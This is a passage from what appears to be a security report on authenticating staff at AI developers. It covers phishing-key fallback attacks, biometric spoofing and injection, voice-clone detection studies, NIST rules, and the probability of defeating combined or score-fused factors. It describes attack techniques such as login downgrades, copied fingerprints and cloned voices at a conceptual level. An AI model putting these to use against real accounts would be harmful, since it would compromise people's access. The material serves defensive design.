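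Cloudflare described the attack on its employees in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). On July 20, at least 76 employees received the messages within a minute, and three of them typed their username and password into the fake page. The page then asked for a one-time code, which it could have relayed before the code expired. But Cloudflare didn't use such codes. It had issued a security key to every employee, and when the attackers tried to log in with the stolen passwords, they couldn't get past the security key requirement.

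Twilio and Cloudflare differed in more than their authentication, and each wrote its own account of what happened. Still, three Cloudflare employees believed the phishing page and the attackers failed to get in anyway, as NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires. Twilio later gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees.

The same fake page was set up to download remote-control software after the victim entered a code. None of Cloudflare's employees got that far, and the company believed its other defenses would have stopped the software. But the download shows that attackers turn to the victim's laptop when a fake login page fails. A state agency blocked by a security key would probably do the same, if it hadn't attacked the laptop first.

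### Falling back to a weaker method

A security key protects an account only if the account requires it. Many companies register a key for each employee but leave the code app active in case someone loses the key. An attacker's fake login page can then display a message that the security key isn't working and request a code instead. The victim, who has seen broken login pages before, types it in. This puts {D}, the fake login page, back on the fault tree's list of single events.

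The security company Proofpoint demonstrated a version of this attack against Microsoft's Entra ID in August 2025. Its relay software identified itself to the login service as a browser that didn't support FIDO, so the service offered another login method. The relay captured the result, bypassing FIDO's cryptography without breaking it. Proofpoint had not seen criminals using the technique at the time.

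WebAuthn lets a person log in on a computer by scanning a QR code with a phone that holds their passkey. In July 2025, the security company Expel reported that criminals had relayed such a QR code through a fake page and got past a victim's FIDO protection. Expel later corrected the report to say that the attackers had obtained the password but the login had not succeeded. For this kind of login, NIST requires a wireless signal between the phone and the computer, with a range of at most 240 meters, and explains that proximity makes it harder to connect a victim's phone to an attacker's machine. A distant attacker can still send the victim a QR code, but the attacker's computer will be out of range of the phone's Bluetooth signal.

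Device codes, which the MadApe kit exploited in 2026, are harder to deal with. The victim signs in at Microsoft's real website, so a security key gives a valid signature. NIST's definition of phishing resistance covers impostor verifiers, so it doesn't cover this attack. A company that doesn't need device codes can turn them off.

Okta found in 2026 that one extortion group could not get past phishing-resistant logins, but this is reassuring only where no weaker login method is available. A developer has to refuse every weaker method on the accounts that matter, including those of contractors and senior managers, who tend to ask for exceptions.

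Strict enforcement makes lost keys more disruptive. A researcher who loses her key can't work until she gets another, and there will be considerable pressure to let her use a code for the day instead, especially during a training run. Registering a spare key in advance removes most of that pressure.

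## Voice, face and fingerprint as evidence of identity

Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by characteristics such as fingerprints, faces and voices, can tie a login or entry through a door to one person's body. A researcher can't lose her fingerprint or lend it to a colleague, as she could a security key. But she leaves copies of it on things she touches, and anyone who has watched her give a talk may have a recording of her voice. A biometric is good evidence of identity only if the system can distinguish the researcher from a copy of her fingerprint, face or voice.

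### How a biometric match works

When a researcher enrolls, a sensor captures a sample, such as an image of her fingertip. Software extracts features from the sample and stores them as a template. When she later touches the sensor, the software extracts features from the new sample and scores their similarity to the template. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software accepts her.

Samples of the same finger vary because a person may press at a different angle or have dry skin, so the matching software makes two kinds of error. The false non-match rate is the proportion of comparisons between samples from the same person that the software rejects. The false match rate is the proportion of comparisons between samples from different people that it accepts. Raising the similarity score required for a match lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

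NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. At 5%, a researcher who uses the sensor four times a day would be turned away about once a week. She can usually try again, so designers tend to set the match threshold high.

A stranger who picks up a researcher's phone and tries all ten fingers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking it, the same as someone with ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN. But testers measure the false match rate with what NIST calls zero-effort impostors, people who present their own fingers without trying to imitate anyone. The rate doesn't measure how often an attacker with a copy of the researcher's fingerprint would succeed, and the copy's score will be similar to her real finger's. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because one high enough to reject a good copy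 would often reject her too.

### Copies and injected samples

In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a copy to the sensor, such as a silicone fingerprint, a photograph or a recording. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a digital sample to the software behind it.

Presentation attack detection looks for signs that a sample comes from a copy instead of a live person. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to test it. The definitions below follow VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* and Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*.

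| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | Copies that the detector classifies as genuine |
| BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine samples that the detector classifies as copies |
| IAPAR, impostor attack presentation accept rate | Copies that get through the complete system, including the matching software |
| RIAPAR | IAPAR combined with the rate at which the system rejects legitimate users |

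APCER and BPCER have to be read together. A detector that rejects everything has an APCER of zero, but nobody can use it.

NIST requires presentation attack detection for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends that testing show an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 0.07, so a product can meet the limit while accepting almost 7% of the copies in the test. That is about 700 times the highest false match rate NIST allows for strangers. A system with this detection may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it has to impose a delay. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.07, an attacker would get in within ten attempts about 52% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because a copy that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason, but the attacker can also make a better copy.

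Buyers can misread a certificate for ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to VU Security, vendors and tender documents often mention "levels" of the standard, but it has none, and the levels belong to the testing program of one laboratory, iBeta. ISO/IEC (2023) also limits the standard to attacks at the capture device and excludes any assessment of overall system security, so a product can do well in the test and still accept an injected sample.

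*Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) lists the other places where an attacker can interfere, including the connections between components, the software that extracts features, the comparison and the template database. An attacker who replaces the researcher's template with his own can then use his own finger, and one who can change the system's final answer from "no" to "yes" doesn't need a matching fingerprint. Injection is much harder when the sensor and the software that reads it are parts of one device, because the attacker has no connection between them to tap. For other designs, NIST recommends checking the sensor, for instance by having it authenticate or supply signed attestation data.

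### Cloned voices and automated checks

A speaker verification system compares a caller's voice with a stored template. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), current cloning software needs only "a few seconds" of the victim's speech, and publicly available tools require no special expertise. Many AI researchers have given hours of recorded talks and interviews. One commercial service offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest attacker class, OC1.

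Voice verification is harder to protect over the telephone. A company can choose the fingerprint sensors on its laptops, but it doesn't control a caller's microphone. The caller can play synthetic speech straight into the line, so the system has to recognize a cloned voice from the sound alone.

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions for software that detects fake speech. For the fifth edition, the organizers collected recordings of almost 2,000 speakers, and 53 teams submitted results. The organizers scored the detectors partly by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. None of the 16 attacks in the final test appeared in the training data, so the detectors faced unfamiliar synthesis methods.

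Wang and colleagues then asked the makers of the five best detectors in the category that allowed outside training data to run them on other speech datasets, and four agreed. Each dataset contributed 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake clips.

| Test recordings | Lowest equal error rate of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3% | 26.6% |
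| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from social media and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Most of these collections are older than ASVspoof 5, so newer and better fakes can't explain the increase. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets, including recording conditions as well as synthesis methods. For teams restricted to the competition's own training data, the hardest attack to detect was an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech, while some recent cloning systems were among the easiest.

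An error rate of 10% would make a detector nearly useless as an alarm. If a company received 1,000 genuine calls for every fake one, its staff would handle about 100 false alarms for each fake, and the detector would still miss one fake in ten.

Results also vary from one attack to another. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a detector with an equal error rate of 3.60% on the ASVspoof 5 test, but the rate for individual attacks ranges from 0.48% to 7.74%. The highest rate is the relevant one if an attacker can try several cloning tools. Seven of the attacks in the ASVspoof 5 competition also altered the speech to mislead the detector, the speaker verification system or both. These generally remained harder to detect, although the gap was much smaller for detectors trained on data from outside the competition.

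The equal error rate overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because testers find the threshold after they know which clips are fake, whereas a company has to choose one in advance. The detector that best separated real from fake speech in the competition's open category had badly scaled scores. At the threshold the organizers had set beforehand, it was no more useful than accepting every clip or rejecting every clip. A simple conversion of its scores largely fixed this, but a buyer would have to know to check for the problem.

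Commercial detectors now have much lower reported error rates. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own detector, cites a public leaderboard on which four competing products have equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 data. The paper calls these figures indicative because the leaderboard doesn't document which part of the data it used. The figures may reflect real progress since the competition, which began in 2024. But the four academic detectors also looked good on this collection, and vendors have had about two years to build products that do well on it. A company considering one of these detectors should test it on its own phone lines with cloning tools that the vendor hasn't seen.

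### Colleagues who recognize a voice

When a manager phones an engineer to ask for urgent access to a cluster, the engineer decides whether the voice sounds like the manager's, and no software checks it.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people can tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's. They used a commercial service to clone 220 speakers from each speaker's recorded responses to just two prompts. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83.3% of the time. The median for two real people with similar voices was 11.1%, so the listeners weren't simply answering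 "same" to every pair.

A second group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They judged 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Employees who were told to be suspicious and were equally accurate would still accept about four clones in ten and would wrongly doubt about a third of their genuine colleagues.

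Other studies report similar results, though they vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis with an average of about 62% for audio, based on only eight results and with a wide confidence interval. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which current software can imitate.

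Most of these listeners had never heard the speakers before, whereas an engineer may have worked with the manager for years. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises this objection to its own experiments and suggests that a clone may be less convincing to somebody who knows the original voice well. People remember the voices of partners and friends well but make more mistakes with voices they know only slightly. In a less encouraging experiment described in the cognitive load paper, researchers cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, and the participants identified the clone correctly in only 37% of cases. A close colleague's voice is probably more familiar than a professor's but less familiar than a friend's, and nobody seems to have tested whether people can recognize a clone of a colleague during an urgent phone call.

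Length may also help the engineer. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and a conversation is unscripted and longer than the study's clips, which averaged about five seconds. But an attacker who has collected an hour of the manager's interviews can give the cloning software far more material than two short recordings.

Recognizing a caller's voice gives an employee some evidence of identity, but not enough to grant access. This is also true at help desks, where callers use cloned voices to try to get accounts reset. If a manager has to request access through a system she logs in to with a security key, an engineer doesn't have to judge her voice.

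### What NIST permits

NIST's final authentication guidelines, published in July 2025, ban voice comparison: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." There is no exception for systems that detect cloned voices, or for voice as one factor among several. The ban is easy to miss because it appears among the rules on presentation attack detection, a page after a general definition of biometrics that lists voice patterns alongside fingerprints and faces.

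The rule covers automated comparison because NIST defines biometrics that way. It doesn't address an engineer recognizing a manager on the phone, which NIST wouldn't count as authentication.

For the biometrics it does permit, NIST sets these conditions:

- The system may use a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, so neither a fingerprint alone nor a fingerprint with a password is enough.
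- The user has to present the biometric for each authentication. An earlier match doesn't carry over.
- The organization must always offer an alternative that is not biometric.
- After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system has adequate presentation attack detection, the system has to turn the biometric off.

NIST gives other reasons for this caution besides false match rates. People can obtain someone's biometric characteristics without consent, by taking a photograph or lifting a fingerprint from an object. Biometric comparison is probabilistic, whereas a password or digital signature is either right or wrong. Storing biometric data, especially in a central database, also creates privacy risks.

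A private AI developer could lawfully ignore these rules in many places, but it would struggle to justify voice verification for access to model weights when it can issue security keys instead.

### Matching on a server or on the user's device

A login system can match a fingerprint centrally or locally. In central matching, the user's sensor sends a sample to a server, which compares it with a stored template. In local matching, a phone, laptop or security key makes the comparison and, if the fingerprint matches, signs the server's challenge, so the fingerprint never reaches the server.

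| What the attacker has | Central matching | Local matching |
|---|---|---|
| A good copy of the fingerprint, but not the user's device | The copy may pass the biometric check at another sensor, or by injection | The copy is useless |
| The user's device, but no copy | The attacker still needs a sample that the server will accept | The attacker needs a copy, or the PIN if the device accepts one |
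| The server's stored records | The attacker gets the templates of everyone enrolled | The attacker gets only public keys |
| The ability to change those records | The attacker can substitute another person's template | The attacker can register another public key |

Local matching helps most in the first row, where an attacker in another country may have an excellent copy of the researcher's fingerprint but can't use it without stealing her key. It doesn't help in the last row, because an attacker who controls the account records succeeds under either design. NIST recommends local matching because attacks on a central verifier can happen on a larger scale.

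If an organization matches biometrics centrally, NIST requires it to authenticate the sensor or device before capturing a sample and to send the data over an encrypted, authenticated connection. NIST also requires a physical authenticator, so a thief with only a copied fingerprint would still lack a factor. If a company ignored that requirement and accepted a face or voice in place of the physical authenticator, a copy of that face or voice would be enough to log in.

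Local matching can give a thief another way in, because devices that accept a fingerprint usually accept a PIN as well, which also satisfies NIST's requirement for an alternative to biometrics. A thief who has stolen the key can then use either a copy of the fingerprint or the PIN, whereas on a device with only a PIN he would need the PIN. People may overlook this weakness when a device is described as "biometric". The fingerprint reader may still improve security in practice, because a user who seldom types her PIN can choose a longer one and gives bystanders fewer chances to watch her enter it.

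The server also has to trust the device about whose finger was scanned. On many phones, anyone who knows the PIN can add another fingerprint. A local match therefore shows that someone enrolled on the device was present. The company can be sure who that person is only if it controls enrollment.

A phone's camera may capture a user's face while she is doing something else. NIST therefore doesn't accept a face capture alone as proof that she meant to log in, and requires a deliberate act such as tapping a button.

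### Fingerprints at the door

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the company. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes the controls as fingerprint scanners for office access. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* adds that OpenAI had tightened entry to its data centers, restricted employees to projects they were cleared for, and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident.

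None of these accounts describes using a fingerprint to unlock the model weights, or fingerprint scanners in the data centers. A scanner at an office entrance does nothing against an attacker who works over the network, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft. It matters for attacks on offline machines, which someone has to reach in person.

Biometrics are better suited to doors than to remote logins. At a door, the company owns the sensor, can protect the wiring behind it, and can enroll each employee in person after staff have checked their passport. A guard can also watch people use the sensor. Serratosa draws this contrast between a portable device, where a false fingerprint is very difficult to spot, and an airport checkpoint, where an officer can look at a traveler's fingers.

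The guard can also be the weak point. Serratosa describes an attacker who disables the automatic system so that staff have to check people themselves, which may be easier to fool. A data center therefore needs a fallback at least as strict as the normal check when a scanner breaks, just as it does when someone loses a security key.

When a scanner compares each finger with every enrolled template, the chance of a false match also grows with the number of people enrolled. With 2,000 employees enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 per comparison, a stranger who presents one finger has about an 18% chance of matching somebody, if the comparisons are independent. If the system requires a badge first, the stranger also needs a badge, and the scanner compares the finger only with the badge holder's template, which reduces the chance of a match to 1 in 10,000.

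### Evidence that can't be lent or replaced

The best argument for biometrics is that they make it harder for employees to lend their access, whether through carelessness or in cooperation with an attacker. An employee can give someone her badge and PIN, and the access log will show nothing unusual. If the door requires her fingerprint, she has to come herself, which makes casual lending impractical and gives her more to explain if she was bribed. She can still hold the door open for someone, so the scanner makes little difference unless the entrance admits one person at a time.

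Biometric authentication also exposes users to physical attack. Serratosa recounts a case in which a thief cut off a car owner's finger to start a car with a fingerprint lock. Coercion is usually milder, but no biometric check can distinguish a willing user from a coerced one, since the sample is genuine in both cases.

The other limit is that people can't replace their fingerprints or faces. A company can cancel a stolen security key within minutes and issue another. If somebody makes a good copy of the researcher's fingerprint, she has only nine other fingers to use, and if somebody copies her face, she has no substitute. Template protection schemes partly solve this by making a stored template revocable, but NIST says that few such products are available. These schemes also protect only the stored template, so a copy made from a fingerprint on a glass would still work against a new template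 of the same finger.

A copied fingerprint would work on every system where its owner has enrolled that finger, which makes it a common cause of failure. If an employee uses the same fingerprint for the data center door and for the security key she carries through it, a thief who has copied the print and stolen her badge and key can pass both checks. Using the fingerprint at the door and only a PIN on the key would prevent the copied print from working for both, at no extra cost.

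## What happens when spoofable factors are combined

One copied fingerprint can pass two checks of the same finger. Factors that an attacker must spoof with different copies can also fail together, and how much this helps the attacker depends partly on how the verifier combines their results.

### Requiring all, accepting any, or adding scores

A verifier can require every factor, accept any one of them, or turn each result into a score and add the scores. "Multi-factor authentication" usually means the first rule. Few companies would write the second rule into a policy, but a login page with a "try another way" link follows it, as does a phone that unlocks with either a fingerprint or a PIN.

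A false acceptance lets an attacker in, and a false rejection turns the real user away. Suppose an attacker passes factor A with probability *a* and factor B with probability *b*, while the user fails them with probabilities *r* and *s*. If the factors are independent for both people, the error rates are:

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Require both factors | *a* × *b* | *r* + *s* − *r* × *s* |
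| Accept either factor | *a* + *b* − *a* × *b* | *r* × *s* |

For example, suppose the attacker passes A 5% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the user fails A 4% of the time and B 2% of the time. A login that requires both admits the attacker in 0.5% of attempts and rejects the user in about 5.9%. A login that accepts either admits the attacker in 14.5% of attempts and rejects the user in 0.08%.

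Many company logins mix the two rules by asking for a password and then either a security key or a code. Suppose an attacker can get the password with probability 0.1, get past the key with probability 0.01 and get a code with probability 0.12, all independently. The chance of getting in is then 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.12 − 0.0012), or about 1.3%. If the company required the key, the chance would be 0.1%. Leaving the code available makes the attacker about 13 times as likely to get in, even if every employee uses a key every day.

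Dependence has opposite effects under the two rules. If one event tends to defeat both factors, their failures overlap, so the attacker is more likely to defeat both but less likely to defeat at least one.

### A voice check and a one-time code

Suppose a company lets staff regain access by phone if they pass an automated voice check and read out a one-time code. NIST bans automated voice comparison, but the pair makes a good example because a voice and a six-digit number seem to have nothing in common. The attacker's chances below are illustrative:

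- The attacker draws the target into a phone call with probability 0.2.
- During a call, the target gives up a code with probability 0.6. The attacker also records enough speech to clone her voice with probability 0.8, whether or not she gives up the code.
- Without a call, public recordings are good enough for a clone with probability 0.3, and the code stays safe.

The attacker gets the code with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and passes the voice check with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Someone who tested each factor separately and assumed independence would multiply these figures and expect the attacker to defeat both factors with probability 0.048.

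The true figure is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096, twice the figure calculated by assuming independence. An attacker who has the code must have made the call, and the call raises the chance of a usable voice sample from an average of 0.40 to 0.80. Adding the voice check to the code therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by a fifth, from 0.12 to 0.096. If the factors were independent, the cut would be three-fifths.

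Even that fifth may be too high, because a target who reads a code aloud also gives the attacker speech to clone, and current cloning software needs only a few seconds of it. If everyone who gives up the code also gives up a usable sample, the joint probability rises to 0.12 and the voice check adds nothing. If the two outcomes overlap as little as possible, the attacker still gets both in 40% of calls, because 0.6 and 0.8 exceed 1 by 0.4 when added, and the joint probability is 0.08. The joint probability therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.12 however the two outcomes are related within a call, and even the lower end is well above 0.048.

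#### Adding a security key

Suppose the company also requires a security key that the attacker gets past with probability 0.01, independently of everything else. The table compares the possible combinations of factors when the company requires every factor listed.

| Factors required | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Voice | 0.40 |
| Code | 0.12 |
| Voice and code | 0.096 |
| Key | 0.01 |
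| Key and voice | 0.004 |
| Key and code | 0.0012 |
| Key, voice and code | 0.00096 |

The key alone is nearly ten times better than the voice check and code together. Adding both to the key gives another tenfold improvement, mostly from the code.

This result depends on the key failing independently. Suppose the key still fails in 1% of all attempts, but only during calls, perhaps because the caller talks some targets into installing remote-control software. It then fails in 5% of calls. The chance of defeating all three factors rises to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0048, five times the figure in the table, even though testing any single factor would give the same result as before.

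#### What changes if the public recordings disappear

A company might try to protect the voice check by removing recordings of its researchers' talks from the internet. The next table varies the chance that public recordings are good enough and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Chance that public recordings suffice | Voice check fails | Product with the code's 0.12 | True joint probability |
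|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.019 | 0.096 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

Removing every recording wouldn't change the attacker's real chance of success, because the attacker needs the code, which comes only from a call, and a call also supplies the voice. But it would make the voice check look much better in a test, and the product of the factors' separate probabilities would fall to a fifth of the true joint probability. Halving the chance of drawing the target into a call would halve the joint probability.

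The factors in the last row are independent, since a call no longer makes a voice sample easier to get. But the voice check is then so weak that independence adds little protection.

### How one copied trait can be enough

With the third rule, known as score fusion, an attacker may need to fake only one factor. Score fusion comes from multimodal biometric systems, which combine traits such as a face and a fingerprint. The software scores how closely each trait matches, combines the scores, and admits the user if the result reaches a threshold. Honest users are less likely to be rejected than if they had to pass on each trait, because a strong face match can make up for a smudged fingerprint.

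Letting a strong score on one trait make up for a weak score on another also helps an attacker. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the total must reach 1. A stranger might score 0.2 for the fingerprint and 0.3 for the face, while the real user scores 0.8 and 0.7. A stranger with a good copy of the user's fingerprint scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and gets in with his own face. If the system had required at least 0.5 on each trait, it would have rejected him because his face scored only 0.3.

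*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) studied what happens when an attacker successfully fakes one trait in a system that combines face and fingerprint scores. False acceptance rose sharply under both of the common fusion rules tested, a weighted sum and the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio divides the probability that a pair of scores would come from the real user by the probability that it would come from an impostor. The results challenged researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would have to fake every trait.

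Johnson, Tan and Schuckers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a system that combined face, fingerprint and iris. According to Akhtar's *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), they introduced a separate measure, the spoof false acceptance rate, for attempts that involve a copy. They suggested setting the threshold where this rate equals the false rejection rate, which keeps out more copies but turns away more real users.

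Both groups simulated most of their attacks. They made no copies for these tests and assumed that a copy would score exactly as well as the real trait, which is the worst case for the defender. That left open whether real copies, which can have bubbles and blurred edges, would score as well.

#### Tests with real copies

Akhtar tested copies of fingerprints made from silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, and photographs of faces on paper or a laptop screen. The fingerprints and faces came from different collections, so Akhtar paired them at random to create artificial users. He used 40% of these users to set the fusion rule and the rest to test it, then averaged the results of 25 runs with different pairings and splits.

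One test used latex fingerprints, photographs of faces and a weighted sum, with the threshold set for 1% false acceptance on the first group.

| What the attacker presented | False acceptance |
|---|---|
| His own face and fingerprint | 0.73% |
| A photograph of the user's face and his own fingerprint | 2.17% |
| A latex copy of the user's fingerprint and his own face | 64.91% |

With one latex fingerprint, the attacker got in about 89 times as often. One copied trait could also be enough to get in with the other fusion rules and materials. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012), from the same research group, reports the same overall result for face and fingerprint systems, but adds that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic.

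The difference between the latex and the photograph probably comes from how the software set its weights. It chose the weights that best separated real users from strangers in training data that contained no copies. A trait that separates them well therefore gets more weight, whether or not it is easy to copy.

Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, found a similar imbalance using scores from 517 people that NIST had published. They simulated fake fingerprints and faces of varying quality, where 0 means that the fake scores like a stranger's and 1 means that it scores like the user's own. If strangers average 10 points and the user averages 110, a fake of quality 0.15 averages 25. In one of their systems, with a threshold that admitted 1% of ordinary impostors, a fake fingerprint only slightly better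 than this let in more than half of attackers. False acceptance rose more slowly with fake faces but still exceeded 10% once the fakes were good enough. The face scores of real users and strangers overlapped more than their fingerprint scores did, so the face check was less help in catching an impostor with a fake fingerprint than the fingerprint check was in catching one with a fake face.

When the score distributions are known exactly, no other rule rejects fewer real users than the likelihood ratio at the same false acceptance rate. But this result applies only to impostors like those in the data, so a rule that is ideal against strangers can do badly against an attacker who has copied a factor. Whether two factors are independent also depends on the attacker.

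These percentages don't predict how a modern product would perform, because the matching software is old, the fingerprint owners helped make the molds, and the systems had no presentation attack detection in these tests. Better detection makes it harder to get a fake trait past the sensor, but if one does get past, a fusion rule that lets one score compensate for another still has the same weakness.

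#### Designing the rule for copies

Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio that allows for attacks. It treats a very good fingerprint score beside a poor face score as a possible sign of a copied fingerprint, rather than as something only the real user could produce. The designer must supply the probability of an attack and a security rating for each trait. Akhtar reused the original values, which were a 1% probability of attack and security ratings of 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the fingerprint. With those values, even a perfect fingerprint score can multiply the evidence in the user's favor by at most about 770, whereas the ordinary likelihood ratio has no such limit.

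Nobody can calculate these inputs from ordinary training data. In a follow-up presentation, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that people had so far judged a trait's security subjectively, for instance as low, medium or high.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, argue against designing a rule around perfect copies. Actual copies scored between strangers and real users, and the pattern depended on the material and the trait. A designer who assumes perfect copies will overestimate the danger and may reject more real users than necessary. The paper proposes simulating a range of copies, including ones unlike any known attack, to estimate a range of failure rates.

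That is a better way to choose a threshold for an airport or a bank. It is less reassuring for a company with a few valuable accounts, because many fake fingerprints scored like a stranger's finger, but some scored almost like the real one. An attacker who can make several copies and test them on the same model of sensor will bring the best one. It is then reasonable for the company to assume a perfect copy when planning, and it can avoid the fusion problem by requiring each trait to pass its own threshold.

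The problem also occurs outside biometrics. A login system might add up points for a familiar laptop, a usual location and a normal time of day. An attacker with the right laptop could then make up for being in the wrong place, unless the system also sets a minimum score for each factor.

### Rating a combination by its strongest parts

A designer without reliable probabilities may prefer to rank factors by the kind of attack each resists. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (Alaca, Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) does this with a chart. The vertical axis shows how hard a credential is to obtain, from guessing it, through copying it remotely, to stealing an object. The horizontal axis shows how hard it is to imitate the user after that. An attacker who has a password only needs to type it in, but one who knows where the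 user works may still have to appear to the server to be there.

The designer places a combination on the chart by taking the higher of the two factors' positions on each axis. A hardware token ranks near the top of the vertical axis because the attacker has to steal it. A location check that resists false reports ranks near the right end of the horizontal axis. The combination is therefore in the top right corner, which no individual method in the comparison reaches.

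Alaca and colleagues warn against accepting that position without question. A thief who gets close enough to steal the token is already in the right place, so he passes the location check with no extra effort. In a fault tree, one theft beside the user would be a cut set, enough by itself to defeat both factors.

The chart can also undervalue a combination. Two factors at the same position stay there when combined, even if the attacker needs separate operations to defeat them. A combination takes the higher position on each axis, which shows the hardest single obstacle but does not show whether the attacker can overcome two obstacles at once.

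Alaca and colleagues also compare combinations property by property, and generally treat a pair as having a security property if either factor has it. This is sound for most attacks when the verifier requires both factors. For example, a password plus a security key resists phishing because the key does. But the combination also inherits any mistaken or outdated rating. Their comparison rates one-time codes as resistant to phishing, so a password plus an app code gets the same rating, although relay phishing defeats both factors.

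### Can a weak extra factor do harm?

Adding a weak factor doesn't weaken the login itself if the verifier requires every factor, since an attacker must still defeat all the others. It can weaken the login if the verifier accepts the new factor as an alternative. With score fusion, it may or may not. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that combined systems generally resisted fakes better than single ones, but not always. A weak fingerprint reader can make a good face matcher easier to defeat if both scores count toward the same total.

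Adding a spoofable factor can weaken security even when the verifier requires every factor, because genuine users who fail the new check need another way in. Suppose a voice check wrongly rejects genuine users 5% of the time and 200 employees use it once a day. About ten of them will fail each day. If they go to a help desk, its staff will get used to resetting access for people who can't log in, and an attacker's request will look routine.

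A company can estimate how much of this it can afford. If an attacker defeats the existing login with probability *a*, and those who do so pass the extra factor with probability *v*, the factor reduces the risk by

*a* × (1 − *v*)

Adding the earlier voice check to the security key reduces the attacker's chance of getting in from 1% to 0.4%. If the new fallback gives the attacker more than about a 0.6% chance of getting in without the key, the company has made its login weaker. If the attacker's chance against the existing login is only 0.1%, a fallback that adds about 0.06% is enough to cancel the voice check's benefit. The better the existing login, the less a weak factor can contribute and the more easily its side effects outweigh that contribution.

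An attacker may also cause rejections on purpose. Serratosa describes an attack that floods a biometric system with noisy samples so that it lowers its acceptance threshold and admits more fakes. Operators may also loosen a threshold for ordinary reasons. Serratosa suspects this happened at London's main airport around the 2012 Olympics, where people on a watch list got through.

Fatigue is harder to measure, and the argument about it rests more on common sense than on data. Someone who answers six prompts a day probably pays less attention to each than someone who answers one, and may not notice a seventh that she didn't trigger. This doesn't apply to what Alaca and colleagues call invisible factors, such as location or the characteristics of a laptop, which the server checks without asking the user to do anything. But these factors can still reject a researcher who travels to a conference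 or replaces her laptop.

False confidence may do more damage than either. A company that multiplies 0.12 by 0.40 believes its phone procedure is twice as strong as it is, and may let that procedure reset accounts it would otherwise have protected with a key. Managers may also extend sessions or postpone buying keys because the login already has "three factors". The extra factor doesn't itself cause these mistakes, and a company could avoid them by calculating the joint failure rate, but companies tend to add weak factors because they expect them to help.

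A weak factor can still be useful even if most attackers pass it, because those who fail can be detected. In the voice example, a fifth of the attackers who have a valid code fail the voice check. An alert for a valid code with a failed voice check would be worth investigating, although most such alerts would come from real employees whom the check had wrongly rejected.

Alaca and colleagues also advise limiting what a failed login reveals. Suppose one secret has 1,000 possible values and the other has 10,000. If the login page shows which secret was wrong, an attacker can find each separately in at most 11,000 guesses. If it shows only that the login failed, the attacker may need up to 10 million guesses. The company can still record the details in its own logs.

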